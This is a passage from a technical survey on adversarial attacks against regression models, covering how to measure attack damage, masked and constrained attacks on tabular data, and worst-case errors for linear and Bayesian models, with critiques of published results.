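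The maximum deviation depends on a single record, which may just contain a typing error. It also tends to grow with the number of records tested, so a maximum over 100 records is not comparable with one over 10,000. A high percentile, such as the deviation that only 1% of records exceed, is usually steadier.

### When errors cancel

The signed mean keeps the plus and minus signs,

M = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ.

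In the example, the mean signed error is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0. The predictions add up to −1 both before and after the attack, so someone who needs only the total is unaffected, although all three predictions have changed.

Errors in random directions largely cancel when there are many predictions. Suppose 10,000 predictions each move by one unit. If the directions are random and independent, roughly half go up and half go down. The sum of n such moves is typically about √n in size, here 100, so the mean shifts by about 100/10,000 = 0.01. If an attacker makes them all go up, the mean shifts by 1, a hundred times as much. If the predictions are house prices and each moves by €1,000, the total is off by about €100,000 when the directions are random and by €10 million when they are all the same. The fooling error is €1,000 per house in both cases.

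The attacker doesn't need perfect coordination. If a share p of the predictions moves up by one unit and the rest move down by one unit, the signed mean is 2p − 1. If 51% move up, the mean is 0.02, twice the typical random shift, and if 60% move up, it is 0.2. A defender can use the same arithmetic to look for a shifted mean.

Errors that no attacker caused can also be correlated, and then they cancel less. For example, a weather forecast that is too warm for a whole region raises many load forecasts together. If every pair of unit-sized errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical shift of the mean is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For 10,000 predictions, a correlation of 0.01 makes this shift about 0.1, ten times as large as for independent errors.

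When an attacker wants errors in one direction, errors in the other should count against the attack. *UniAda* therefore multiplies each deviation by +1 or −1, according to the direction the attacker chose, before averaging. It avoids absolute and squared values because they would reward a turn to the wrong side. One of the attacks it compares, a simple one-step method, was meant to make a driving model accelerate. Across seven real-world videos, the average change in predicted speed ranged from −7.55 to 3.55 km/h, with an overall mean of −0.41 km/h. This mean correctly shows that the attack failed, but it would be misleading as evidence that the model is stable. The mean absolute value of the seven averages is 2.8 km/h, and positive and negative changes may also cancel within each video.

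The sign of the error also matters when the attacker computes the perturbation. DeepBillboard, another attack in the comparison, updates its perturbation according to the absolute steering error. The goal was a right turn, but on three of the seven videos DeepBillboard moved the average prediction to the left. *UniAda* suggests that ignoring the sign may be the reason.

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on the road in a driving simulator to make a car leave its lane or crash. A crash either happens or doesn't, which gives a search method no way to rank failed attempts, so they considered three other measures: the sum of the steering angles while the line is in view, the total absolute difference from the normal steering angles, and the distance between the car's path and its normal path.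 Only the sum lets the attacker choose the side on which the car leaves the road. But a car that swerves right and then equally far left can have the same sum as one that drives straight, even if it hits something in between. The absolute difference and the path distance would both reflect the swerve.

### How far is far enough?

The success rate is the share of predictions that move by more than a threshold θ,

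S(θ) = (number of records with |dᵢ| > θ) / n.

In the example, it is 100% for θ = 0.5, 33% for θ = 1.5 and 0% for θ = 2.5. If only upward moves count, it falls to 33% for θ = 0.5.

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* sets θ to 0.3 on its steering scale and gives two reasons. A steady deviation of 0.3, when drawn on a picture of the road, clearly takes the car in the wrong direction, and the success rates of all five attacks in the paper start to fall once the threshold reaches 0.3. Only the first is a good reason for choosing θ, because it concerns the harm, while the success rates just describe the attacks.

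On one road image in that paper, the five attacks moved the prediction by 0.07, 0.31, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.72. Four of these deviations exceed the threshold of 0.3, but only three would exceed a threshold of 0.35. The deviation of 0.31 came from an attack designed to find a perturbation that moves the prediction by 0.3, so a result just above the threshold is expected.

A different threshold can also change which attack looks stronger. Against one driving model in *UniAda*, an attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image has a success rate of 86.2% when the threshold θ is 3.5 degrees, compared with 83.3% for DeepBillboard. At 28 degrees, DeepBillboard does better, with 34.3% compared with 15.1%. The paper's own attack has the highest success rate at both thresholds, but that rate falls from 96.3% to 45.4%.

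Reporting S(θ) over a range of thresholds solves this problem. The curve shows the full distribution of the deviations' sizes, and the area under it equals the fooling error. In the example, S is 1 up to θ = 1, then 1/3 up to θ = 2, and zero after that, so the area is 1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33.

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the reference point as well as the threshold. Meng and colleagues first define their target as a prediction at least t above the true value, but their algorithms and success rates use a prediction at least t above the model's clean prediction. These definitions can give opposite results. With t = 1, the attack on record 2 of the example succeeds under the first definition, because the attacked prediction is 1 and the true value is 0, but fails under the second, because the attack lowered the prediction from 2 to 1.

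Meng and colleagues' results also show that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the measure. In their drowsiness experiment, an optimisation method reached the target on 99.94% of records, and a method that follows the sign of the gradient did so on 99.54%. The optimisation method also changed the recordings only about a third as much, so they reasonably call it more effective. But the gradient method overshot the target more often and produced the higher RMSE, 0.279 against 0.237, so an attacker who wanted the largest errors would prefer it.

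### Choosing a measure and reporting it

The right measure depends on who suffers from the errors.

| Harm | Suitable measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong total | Signed mean | 0 |
| Many wronged individuals | Mean absolute deviation, with the share beyond a threshold | 1.33, with one in three beyond 1.5 |
| One disaster | Largest error or a high percentile | Largest error rises from 4 to 5 |
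| A generally less accurate model | MAE or RMSE | 2.33 to 3.00, or 2.65 to 3.42 |

When the harm is a wrong total, the signed mean is the only one of these measures that measures it directly. If some records matter more than others, each deviation needs a weight, such as the number of identical flats that one valuation covers. When the harm is to individuals, errors in opposite directions should not cancel, since a homeowner whose valuation is too low gains nothing from a neighbour's being too high. Where the truth is known, counting the people whose error grew is better than taking the mean absolute deviation, which also counts changes that make a prediction more accurate. When the harm is a disaster, even the maximum deviation is only a proxy, because a large steering error on an empty road may do nothing while a smaller one beside a lorry could kill someone. Gupta and colleagues' percentage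 measure does not fit any of these harms well.

Whatever the measure, a study should report the clean error next to the attacked one, not just the percentage increase. If one model's MAE rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and another's from 1.0 to 1.5, the first has the larger percentage increase, but the second is far less accurate under attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) raises the same problem for classifiers, where a summary of accuracy under growing attacks depends on the starting accuracy and so can't fairly compare models that start at different levels. It also argues that results are hard to compare across studies because some report the success rate at a fixed perturbation limit and others report the median perturbation needed for success. For regression, reporting the deviation at several values of ε would serve both purposes.

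A study should also test random noise of the same size as the attack, to show how much of the damage requires an attacker. Meng and colleagues added noise at least as large as their perturbations, and it left the RMSE unchanged to four decimal places and never reached the target. This is partly due to geometry. With k input variables, a perturbation in a random direction typically moves a nearly linear model only 1/√k times as much as the worst perturbation of the same ℓ2 length. One second of EEG from 32 electrodes, at 250 readings a second, contains 8,000 numbers, so the factor is about 1/90. With four variables it is 1/2, and in Gupta and colleagues' power-plant data, which have four, noise moved the predictions about a third as far as the attack did. Doing more damage than random noise is therefore much easier with images and recordings than with tables that have few variables.

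A joint attack should be compared with separate attacks on each record under the same perturbation limits. Noise is not enough as a baseline, because separate attacks would beat it too. If the aggregate is the signed mean, the separate attacker should push each prediction as far as possible in a random direction. The difference between the joint and separate results then measures what coordination adds.

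## What can an attacker do who reaches only some of the input variables?

An attacker who can't change some variables, such as a registered floor area or an airline's name, can attack only through the others. The worst perturbation over all variables overstates the danger from such an attacker. The method of Gupta and colleagues starts from the best attack on all the variables, then restricts it to a chosen subset.

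### The attack on all variables

The attacker looks for the perturbation e that makes the ℓq norm of f(x+e) − y as large as possible, where y is the true value. The norm combines the errors of several outputs into one number, and with a single output it is just the absolute error. The perturbation has to satisfy

‖Σ^(−1/2) e‖ ≤ δ

in the ℓp norm. Here δ is the perturbation level and Σ is typically the covariance matrix of the input variables. If Σ contains only variances, the formula divides each variable's change by its standard deviation. If it also contains covariances, changes that follow the usual pattern of the data count as small and changes that break it count as large. Take two variables with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Under the ℓ2 norm, raising both by 1 has size 1.05, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 has size 3.16.

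The first step is to replace the network by its linear estimate, f(x+e) ≈ f(x) + Je, with J the Jacobian, and to assume that the clean prediction is about right. The error under attack is then simply Je. Balda and colleagues had already built attacks on the Jacobian, mainly for images. Writing e as δΣ^(1/2)u turns the problem into

maximise the ℓq norm of JΣ^(1/2)u over all u whose ℓp norm is at most 1.

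Equation (4) of the paper has "minimize", which must be a slip for "maximize", because minimizing would give u = 0. The maximum is the (p,q) norm of the scaled Jacobian M = JΣ^(1/2), which is the most that M can stretch a vector of size 1. Multiplying this norm by δ gives the estimated deviation.

For some pairs of norms, a formula gives the best u directly. The last column of the table shows the result for a network with two inputs and two outputs whose scaled Jacobian has rows (4, 0) and (3, 5).

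| Norms | Best u | Largest value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = q = 2 | The direction that M stretches most (its leading right singular vector) | Largest singular value of M | u = (0.71, 0.71), value 6.32 |
| p = q = ∞ | The signs of the entries in the row with the largest sum of absolute values | That sum | u = (1, 1), value 8 |
| p = q = 1 | 1 for the column with the largest sum of absolute values, 0 elsewhere | That sum | u = (1, 0), value 7 |

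With a single output, M has one row, and with a diagonal Σ these are the familiar gradient rules, applied to rescaled variables.

The linear estimate predicts deviations of the same size for e and −e, so in the second step the attacker runs the real network on both and keeps the one whose output is further from the true value. If several rows or columns tie, the attacker has a few more candidates to try. This step involves no approximation and avoids the zero gradient that stalls other methods when a prediction is exactly right. If the true value is unknown, the attacker uses the model's clean prediction instead. Gupta and colleagues also tried further gradient steps, but for q = 2 these improved the result only marginally.

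### Leaving variables alone

The attacker confines the attack with a mask D, a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 for the variables they can reach and 0 for the rest. Replacing Σ^(1/2) with DΣ^(1/2)D in the calculation makes the perturbation zero for every variable they can't reach.

The simpler method of computing the attack on all variables and then deleting the forbidden changes is suboptimal, as Gupta and colleagues remark. Record 1 of the three invented records shows why. Its gradient is (3, 4), and the best perturbation of length 0.1 is (0.06, 0.08). If the attacker can't change the second variable, deleting its change leaves (0.06, 0) and a deviation of 0.18. An attacker who plans for the first variable alone moves it by the full 0.1 and gets a deviation of 0.3.

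In that case the attacker could compensate by enlarging what is left of the attack, but with correlated variables there may be nothing left to enlarge. An example is the earlier pair of variables with correlation 0.8, with a gradient of (1, −1.25) and an ℓ2 limit of δ.

| Attack | Perturbation | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Both variables | (0, −0.6δ) | 0.75δ |
| Both variables, then delete the change to variable 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
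| Variable 1 only, within the original limit | (0.6δ, 0) | 0.6δ |
| Variable 1 only, with the paper's mask | (0.89δ, 0) | 0.89δ |

The best joint change to the two variables leaves variable 1 unchanged, because raising it while lowering variable 2 would go against their correlation and use too much of the limit. The shortcut therefore fails completely, although moving variable 1 alone achieves 80% of the full effect.

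The mask in the last row produces a larger deviation than the attack on both variables, which should be impossible. This happens because a change of 0.89δ to variable 1 alone has size 1.49δ under the original limit, about 50% more than allowed. To keep the original ℓ2 limit, the attacker should use the covariance of the open variables with the forbidden ones held fixed. In the example that is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whose square root is the 0.6 in the third row. If Σ is diagonal, the mask gives the same result.

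### Tests on wine, shellfish and flights

In 2021 Gupta and colleagues tried the attack on four data sets. Three are used to predict the output of a power plant from 4 variables, the quality of red wines from 11, and the age of abalone, a shellfish, from 8. The fourth is the flight data, with 739,891 test records. For comparison, they perturbed the same records with Gaussian, uniform and binary noise, rescaled to meet the same limit. The table gives the results for p = q = 2 at a level of 0.1. The fooling error is the average distance between clean and corrupted predictions.

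| Data | Mean absolute error: clean | With Gaussian noise | Under attack | Fooling error: Gaussian noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0103 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 |
| Wine | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Abalone | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Flights | 0.0092 | 0.0096 | 0.0209 | 0.0026 | 0.0118 |

On the flight data, the attack more than doubled the error, while Gaussian noise raised it by only 4%. The other two kinds of noise had similarly small effects.

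On the abalone data set, the attack moved the predictions 14 times as far as noise did. For geometric reasons, an attack on a nearly linear model with about ten input columns can move predictions, on average, only about 4 times as far as random perturbations of the same size. The attack and the noise were therefore probably not the same size in the same norm, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The attack still clearly beats noise on all four data sets.

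The flight data also suggest that an attacker can do a lot with very few variables. Under an ℓ1 limit, with a diagonal Σ, the best attack changes only one variable per flight, though the variable may differ between flights. This attack produced a fooling error of 0.0095, four fifths of the ℓ2 figure. An ℓ∞ limit, which lets the attacker change every variable at once, gave 0.022. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on classifiers of tabular data, also finds that ℓ∞ attacks succeed more often than ℓ2 attacks but make less realistic changes.

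Gupta and colleagues then retrained their networks with spectral normalisation, which caps how much each layer can stretch its input. The fooling error fell from 0.0118 to 0.0091 on the flights, from 0.72 to 0.23 on abalone and from 0.12 to 0.017 on wine. On the power plant it hardly changed, from 0.0040 to 0.0039. The paper doesn't report the clean errors of the retrained networks next to these figures, so the sevenfold improvement on wine may have come with a loss of accuracy.

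### The wine result

The masked attack left out the categorical variables in the abalone and flight data, one variable in the power plant data, and three in the wine data. The fooling errors below are again for a level of 0.1.

| Data | Variables attacked | Fooling error: all variables | Chosen variables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 3 of 4 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |
| Wine | 8 of 11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
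| Abalone | 7 of 8 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Flights | 10 of 14 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

If the power plant's four variables were equally influential and uncorrelated, losing access to one would reduce the effect of an ℓ2 attack to √(3/4), or 87%, of its full value. The measured figure is close to this, at 85%.

The wine result can't be right as a comparison of worst cases. Any perturbation of 8 variables is also a perturbation of all 11 with 3 of the changes set to zero, so under the same limit, the true maximum over 11 must be at least as large as the maximum over 8. Rounding could turn a tie into 0.12 for all 11 variables and 0.13 for 8, but the order is the same at a level of 0.2, where the values are 0.21 and 0.22.

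If the limit really was the same, the method missed the maximum for all 11 variables. That is quite plausible, since the method relies on a linear estimate and the wine network seems to be the least linear of the four. Doubling the level doubled or nearly doubled the fooling error on the other three data sets, but on wine the error rose only from 0.12 to 0.21. Another possible reason is that Gupta and colleagues choose the sign that takes the prediction further from the true score, while the fooling error in the table measures the distance from the clean prediction. Both signs give the same fooling error in a linear network, but in a nonlinear one the chosen sign may give the smaller error.

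Alternatively, the limit may have been different. If Σ contained the correlations between the wine variables, the mask would have allowed larger perturbations of the eight variables than the original limit does, as in the example with two variables. The paper doesn't specify which Σ was used, so the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

An attack shows only that at least a certain amount of damage is possible, and a better attack might do more. An attacker with access to all 11 variables will do at least as well by also computing the attack on various subsets and keeping the most damaging result that respects the limit.

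### Categories can't move a little

Leaving out the categorical variables made almost no difference on the abalone and flights datasets, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that categorical data have little effect on the attack. This is true of their attack, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if an attacker changed a category.

A network needs numerical inputs, so the airline is usually one-hot encoded, with one column per airline, a 1 for the actual airline and a 0 for the others. Switching airlines turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, a change with an ℓ2 length of √2 ≈ 1.41 before any rescaling. The highest level in the tests was 0.2. Within that limit, the attack can only produce impossible inputs, such as a flight that belongs 90% to one airline and 10% to another. The result shows that the network's slope in these columns is small, but a complete switch could still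 change the predicted arrival time considerably.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes a problem with using one ℓ2 limit for both numerical and categorical variables. A tight limit prevents almost all changes of category, while a limit loose enough to allow them also allows disproportionately large perturbations.

When there are few categories, the attacker can try them all and run the attack on the continuous variables for each. If only the aircraft category can change, this takes six runs per flight. If the airline, departure slot and arrival slot can change too, it takes 5,586 runs per flight (19 airlines × 6 aircraft categories × 7 departure slots × 7 arrival slots), or about four billion for the whole test set.

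### Which variables are worth reaching?

Some variables are much more useful to an attacker than others. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* tests this with a winery that reports slightly false laboratory values to a rating agency, to push the estimated value of its wine towards a target of 3. The agency's model is a small neural network that uses 11 variables. At a perturbation limit of 0.5, the typical distance from the target (the RMSE) was 0.43 when the attacker changed only the 7 most predictive variables, and 1.36 when it changed only the 7 least predictive. These two sets share at least three variables, so the difference between good and bad variables is probably larger than the difference between these two results.

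The same paper shows that, for linear regression under an ℓ2 limit ε, an attacker can reach a target prediction exactly when the required shift is at most ε times the length of the coefficient vector. If the attacker can change only some variables, the length is calculated from those variables' coefficients alone. For example, with coefficients (3, 4) and a limit of 0.1, the attacker can reach a target 0.4 away by changing both variables or only the second, but not by changing only the first.

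Another way to find the weak variables is to simulate an attack and measure how much it changes each one. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) do this in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, where they simulate sellers and wine producers who alter their records to get a higher valuation. Their main purpose is to train linear models that withstand such attacks. In their data on 414 houses, the attacker changed the distance to the nearest metro station a lot, and they conclude that this variable is the most resilient because the attacker had to change it so much. The attacker changed longitude and the date of the sale very little, so they call these the easiest to exploit.

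This reading is probably backwards. Under an ℓ2 limit, an attacker on a linear model moves each variable in proportion to its coefficient, so the most influential variables move most. The simulated seller most likely leaves the longitude alone because changing it achieves little. A fairer test would be to forbid changes to one variable at a time and measure how much weaker the attack becomes.

Benfield and colleagues also limit the attacker less than it seems. They require a minimum cosine similarity between the original and the altered record, which restricts the angle between the two lists of numbers but ignores their length. Multiplying every variable by 1.8 leaves the similarity at 1, but it also multiplies the prediction by 1.8, because their model is a weighted sum with no constant term. A seller could in principle reach any higher price this way, unless another rule keeps the variables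 in a sensible range. Benfield and colleagues note that the attacker's problem has many optimal solutions, so how far each variable moves may also depend on which solution the algorithm finds.

With many records, the attacker may have to choose one set of variables for all of them, for example by breaking into one column of a database. In the three invented records, each with a limit of 0.1, changing only the first variable moves the predictions by 0.3, 0.4 and 0, while changing only the second moves them by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The total change is 1.0 if the attacker can pick the better variable for each record, but at most 0.9 if the same variable must be used for all three. This shared choice links the records, even though each has its own limit and prediction. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best variables are, to first order, those with the largest average absolute gradient over the records. Under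 an ℓ2 limit the variables interact, so the best pair may not be the two that are best individually.

### Variables that depend on each other

So far, we have assumed that an attacker can change every open variable freely. In real tables, the values must follow rules, and Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers deal with these rules in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. They found 61 attacks in 53 papers, and 58 of those attacks were for classifiers. The method of Gupta and colleagues is one of the few exceptions. In principle, researchers can adapt a classifier attack to regression by changing its objective, but Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues found that the necessary theory and evaluation methods are missing.

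An attacker can use a mask to leave unchanged any variables that can't change, such as a date of birth. If a variable has to be a whole number or stay within a range, the attacker usually rounds or clips the result. Rules that connect several variables are harder to satisfy. One of the review's examples is a credit record in which total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt.

Suppose a model that predicts an interest rate has the gradient (2, 1, −2) for mortgage debt, card debt and total debt, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. If the attacker ignores the rule that the total must equal the sum of the other two, raising the first two and lowering the total gives a deviation of 0.5. But a simple check of the sum would expose the record. If the attacker then corrects the total, it ends up 0.2 above its original value, and the deviation becomes 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the attack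 lowers the prediction instead of raising it.

The attacker does better to account for the rule from the start. Each unit of mortgage debt also adds a unit to the total, so its net effect on the prediction is 2 − 2 = 0. For card debt, the net effect is 1 − 2 = −1. The best attack is therefore to lower card debt by 0.1 and let the total fall with it, which raises the prediction by 0.1. This is a fifth of the increase calculated for the unrestricted attack, and card debt moves in the opposite direction. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, ConAML, an attack on industrial control systems, uses a similar method. It computes gradients for the independent variables and adjusts the dependent ones to match.

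Inequality constraints and categorical variables require other techniques. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) designed an attack on classifiers for tables with categorical, fixed and related variables. It first tries a fast gradient method that repairs violated constraints as it runs. Where that fails, it switches to a slower genetic search, which mutates and recombines candidate records. Using the attack on a regression model would first require a threshold for deciding when it has succeeded.

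*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) simulates an attack that doesn't use gradients. The attacker disguises malicious network traffic by moving each record part of the way towards the average harmless record. Categorical variables such as the protocol stay fixed, packet and byte counts remain whole numbers, and the number of retransmitted bytes can't exceed the total. Even so, the paper acknowledges that real traffic with these values may not be possible. If an attacker alters many records in this way, they become more alike the further they move, until all of them have the same values in every variable the attacker can change. A defender who looks at the whole set could notice that, even if each record looks ordinary by itself.

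*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), also on network traffic, imposes no such rules and treats every variable as changeable. It states that its results measure the weakness of the models, which may differ from what an attacker could do on a real network. It also tests random noise of equal size, and on one data set noise alone fooled a model called TabICL almost as often as the optimised attack did at the larger limits.

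Sometimes the rules also connect different records, because data engineers often compute input variables from several rows. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2025), for example, considers variables that summarise a user's activity over a period of time. The attacker then alters the raw data, so the limit on the attack should apply to that data rather than to the model's input variables. If a model of electricity demand uses the average load over the past 24 hours, one false hourly reading shifts that variable by 1/24 of the reading's error in each of the next 24 records. A mask on the columns of a single record cannot describe this change because it affects several records.

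## What is the worst attack when every record has its own limit?

An attacker who can alter fourteen variables in each of 200 flight records has 2,800 numbers to choose. If every flight has its own limit and the attacker wants the largest total harm, the search splits into 200 separate searches, each over fourteen numbers.

### Why the problem splits

Let hᵢ(eᵢ) be the harm that the perturbation eᵢ does to the prediction for record i, such as its absolute deviation or its squared error. The attacker wants to

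maximise h₁(e₁) + … + hₙ(eₙ), with ‖eᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ for every i.

Let Hᵢ be the largest harm possible on record i alone. No joint attack can do more than Hᵢ to record i, and attacking each record separately reaches every Hᵢ at once. The worst total is therefore H₁ + … + Hₙ, and the worst joint attack consists of the worst single attack on each of the n records.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's form, so it holds for a deep network as well as a linear formula. It also holds when the limits differ between records or the attacker gives some records more weight. For the three invented records, the largest deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so the worst total is 1.2.

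The same reasoning applies to the maximum and the median of the absolute deviations, because neither falls when a single deviation grows. For a signed total that may be wrong in either direction, the only joint decision is whether to raise every prediction or lower every prediction. The attacker computes the best plan for each and keeps the one that shifts the total more.

The proof fails when a constraint applies to the whole set, because the n best perturbations may violate it together. Suppose the operator knows the average of each input variable over the three records and checks it. The perturbations then have to add up to zero, but the three best ones don't, even if the attacker reverses some of them. The best plan that passes the check raises prediction 1, lowers prediction 2, and uses the perturbation of record 3 to balance the other two. The deviations are then about 0.49, −0.46 and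 0.13, so their absolute values total 1.08 instead of 1.2. If the attacker has to raise all three predictions, the check reduces the total further, to 0.77.

### Which records should the attacker pick?

An attacker who can change only k of the n records has to compare them, and so can no longer treat them independently. When the total error is a sum, the attacker computes each Hᵢ separately and picks the k records with the largest values. To first order, a record's largest deviation is ε times the length of its gradient, so one gradient per record is enough to rank them. If the attacker can change two of the three invented records, the best choice is records 1 and 2, which gives a total of 1.0.

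A median needs more care, as the same three records show.

| Records attacked | Total deviation | Median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

If the attacker alters only one record, the median stays at zero, and once they have altered two, altering the third adds nothing. In general, the attacker has to alter about half of the records to move the median. How much altering a record adds to the median depends on which others the attacker has already altered, so we can no longer describe the problem by giving each record a fixed value.

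Squared error changes the ranking too. If a record's clean error is r and the attacker can move its prediction by D in either direction, the squared error grows by at most 2|r|D + D². Suppose the model predicts record 1 perfectly and is wrong by 1 on record 3. Attacking record 1 adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the total squared error, while attacking record 3 adds 2 × 0.2 + 0.2² = 0.44, even though record 3 is much less sensitive. Only an attacker who knows the true values can rank the records this way.

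### An exact answer for linear regression

For a linear model, the residual of a record is r = y − x·β, the true value minus the prediction. The perturbation e changes it to r − e·β, and

|r − e·β| ≤ |r| + |e·β| ≤ |r| + ε‖β‖*.

The dual norm ‖β‖* is by definition the largest |e·β| that a perturbation of size 1 can produce, which gives the second inequality. An attacker who uses that perturbation at full size ε, with the sign that pushes the prediction away from the true value, turns both inequalities into equalities. The worst squared error is therefore

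(|r| + ε‖β‖*)².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* proves this for any norm and extends the result to other convex loss functions. Because the problem splits, the worst average over a set is the average of these squares. Multiplying them out gives

mean squared error + 2ε‖β‖* × mean absolute error + ε²‖β‖*².

Xie and Huo's *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* gives this expansion for an ℓ∞ limit, where ‖β‖* is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

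Suppose two records have residuals 3 and 4, with ‖β‖* = 2 and ε = 0.5. The clean mean squared error is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, and the mean absolute error is 3.5. Since ε‖β‖* = 1, the worst-case mean squared error is 12.5 + 2 · 1 · 3.5 + 1² = 20.5. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since the attack increases the residuals to 4 and 5, and (16 + 25)/2 = 20.5.

You can calculate the worst-case error from the clean mean absolute error, the clean RMSE and the model's coefficients, without running an attack. The worst mean absolute error is exactly ε‖β‖* higher than the clean one, here 4.5 instead of 3.5. The RMSE can rise by at most the same amount, and here it goes from 3.54 to 4.53.

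A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so every record is an equally good target for an attacker who wants large deviations. But an attacker who wants a large squared error should pick the records with the largest residuals. Attacking only the record with residual 4 raises the mean squared error to 17, while attacking only the other record raises it to 16.

The choice of norm can matter more than the choice of ε. If β has 100 coefficients of 0.1 each, its ℓ2 norm is 1 and its ℓ1 norm is 10. An attacker who can change every variable by up to ε can therefore shift a prediction ten times as far as an attacker whose perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε.

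Xie and Huo also consider separate limits for groups of variables within a record, such as a set of related genes. If each group has its own ℓ2 limit, ‖β‖* becomes the sum of the ℓ2 lengths of the groups' coefficients, each multiplied by how loose that group's limit is. For example, if the first group has coefficients (3, 4), the second has the single coefficient 2, and both limits are 0.1, the largest deviation is 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7. One ℓ2 limit of 0.1 on all three variables would allow a deviation of 0.54, and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 would allow 0.9. The groups contribute separately, as records do, because each has its own limit and their effects add up.

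### Searching for the worst case in a neural network

Neural networks have no such formula, so attackers and testers usually search by projected gradient ascent. The search starts from a random perturbation within the limit. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the harm at the current perturbed record, moves the perturbation a little in that direction, and brings it back within the limit if needed. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, for example, a perturbation of (0.09, 0.12) has length 0.15, so the program shrinks it to (0.06, 0.08). Under an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each entry separately. After a fixed number of steps, it keeps the most harmful perturbation it has found.

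The program can do this for a whole test set at once. The gradient of the total harm with respect to eᵢ depends only on record i, so one run over n records gives the same result as n separate runs. But if the program scales its steps by the gradient of the whole set, records with small gradients barely move, and the joint attack can do less harm than separate attacks.

Like any attack, the search gives only a lower bound on the worst harm. Depending on where it starts, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum even though a higher one exists within the record's limit. When the results for many records are added together, these shortfalls add up too. More steps and more starting points can raise the bound, but an upper bound requires a proof about the model, called a certificate.

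### Attacks on Bayesian regression

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* uses this kind of search with an ℓ2 limit on each record. A Bayesian model averages its predictions over many plausible sets of parameters instead of committing to one. Let m(x) be that average and T the value the attacker wants. The gradient of the squared distance between them is

2(m(x) − T) × (gradient of m at x).

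The attacker usually has to estimate both factors by sampling sets of parameters. The method draws a separate sample for each factor because using the same sample for both would bias the estimate of their product.

The table shows the results for Bayesian linear models of white wine quality, the heating load of buildings, and Californian house prices. The target was again twice the average of the training data, and all figures are RMSEs over the test records.

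| Data | Error against the truth: ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | Distance from target: ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.90 | 2.04 | 4.75 | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Heating | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.90 | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| Housing | 0.80 | 2.31 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

On the wine data, the attack made the error five times as large. It moved the predictions about 1.9 towards the target at ε = 0.2 and about 4.6 at ε = 0.5. This shift is roughly proportional to ε, as the linear formula predicts.

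In the housing figures, the error hardly rises between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.5 because the predictions had almost reached the target, and the attacker had no reason to push them further. An attacker who simply wanted large errors would have continued. At ε = 0.2 the attack moved the predictions 1.9 closer to the target, which requires a coefficient vector of length at least about 9.5. The worst RMSE at ε = 0.5 must therefore be at least about 4.8, twice the figure in the table.

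The closed form also shows that the paper's introductory example is inconsistent. The example uses artificial data from a linear model with coefficients −1 and 2. This coefficient vector has length 2.24, so a perturbation of length 0.2 can move the prediction by at most about 0.45. The paper reports a change from −0.5 to 1.9, so either the coefficients or the scale of ε must differ from what it states.

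For a neural network, the search method affects how large an ε the attack needs. In the example of the winery that reports false laboratory values, the repeated search reached its target at ε = 0.5. A simpler attack, which computes the gradient once and takes a single step, needed a larger ε and gave less stable results. This was despite a looser limit, since it could move each of the eleven variables by ε, which allows an ℓ2 length up to √11 ≈ 3.3 times that of the repeated search at the same ε. The simpler attack may have done worse partly because a single full step can overshoot a target. Someone who tested this network with only the one-step attack would probably think it safer than it is.

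### What if only some records change?

Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, varied the share of records under attack. They simulated a 5G base station in central Boston and trained a linear model on data from 105,842 simulated users. The model predicts path loss, which is how much the signal weakens, in decibels, from variables such as the user's distance and the signal's arrival time. They then used a one-step gradient attack to try to make the predicted losses too high, which in a real network could cut users off from the station.

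They tried altering between 20% and 99.999% of the records. Altering practically every record raised the mean squared error from 38.51 to 51.40 and lowered R², the share of the variation that the model explains, from 0.80 to 0.72. They also tried four values of ε. The largest raised the error sharply, but they considered it unsuitable for an attack because such a strong deviation would look like an anomaly. For the remaining settings, they report only that the changes were insignificant.

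That is hard to believe of a linear model at the smaller shares. If the altered records are a random sample, each adds the same amount to the error on average, so at a given ε the rise should be proportional to the share altered. The mean squared error should be about 41.1 when 20% of the records are altered and about 50.8, almost the full effect, when 95% are.

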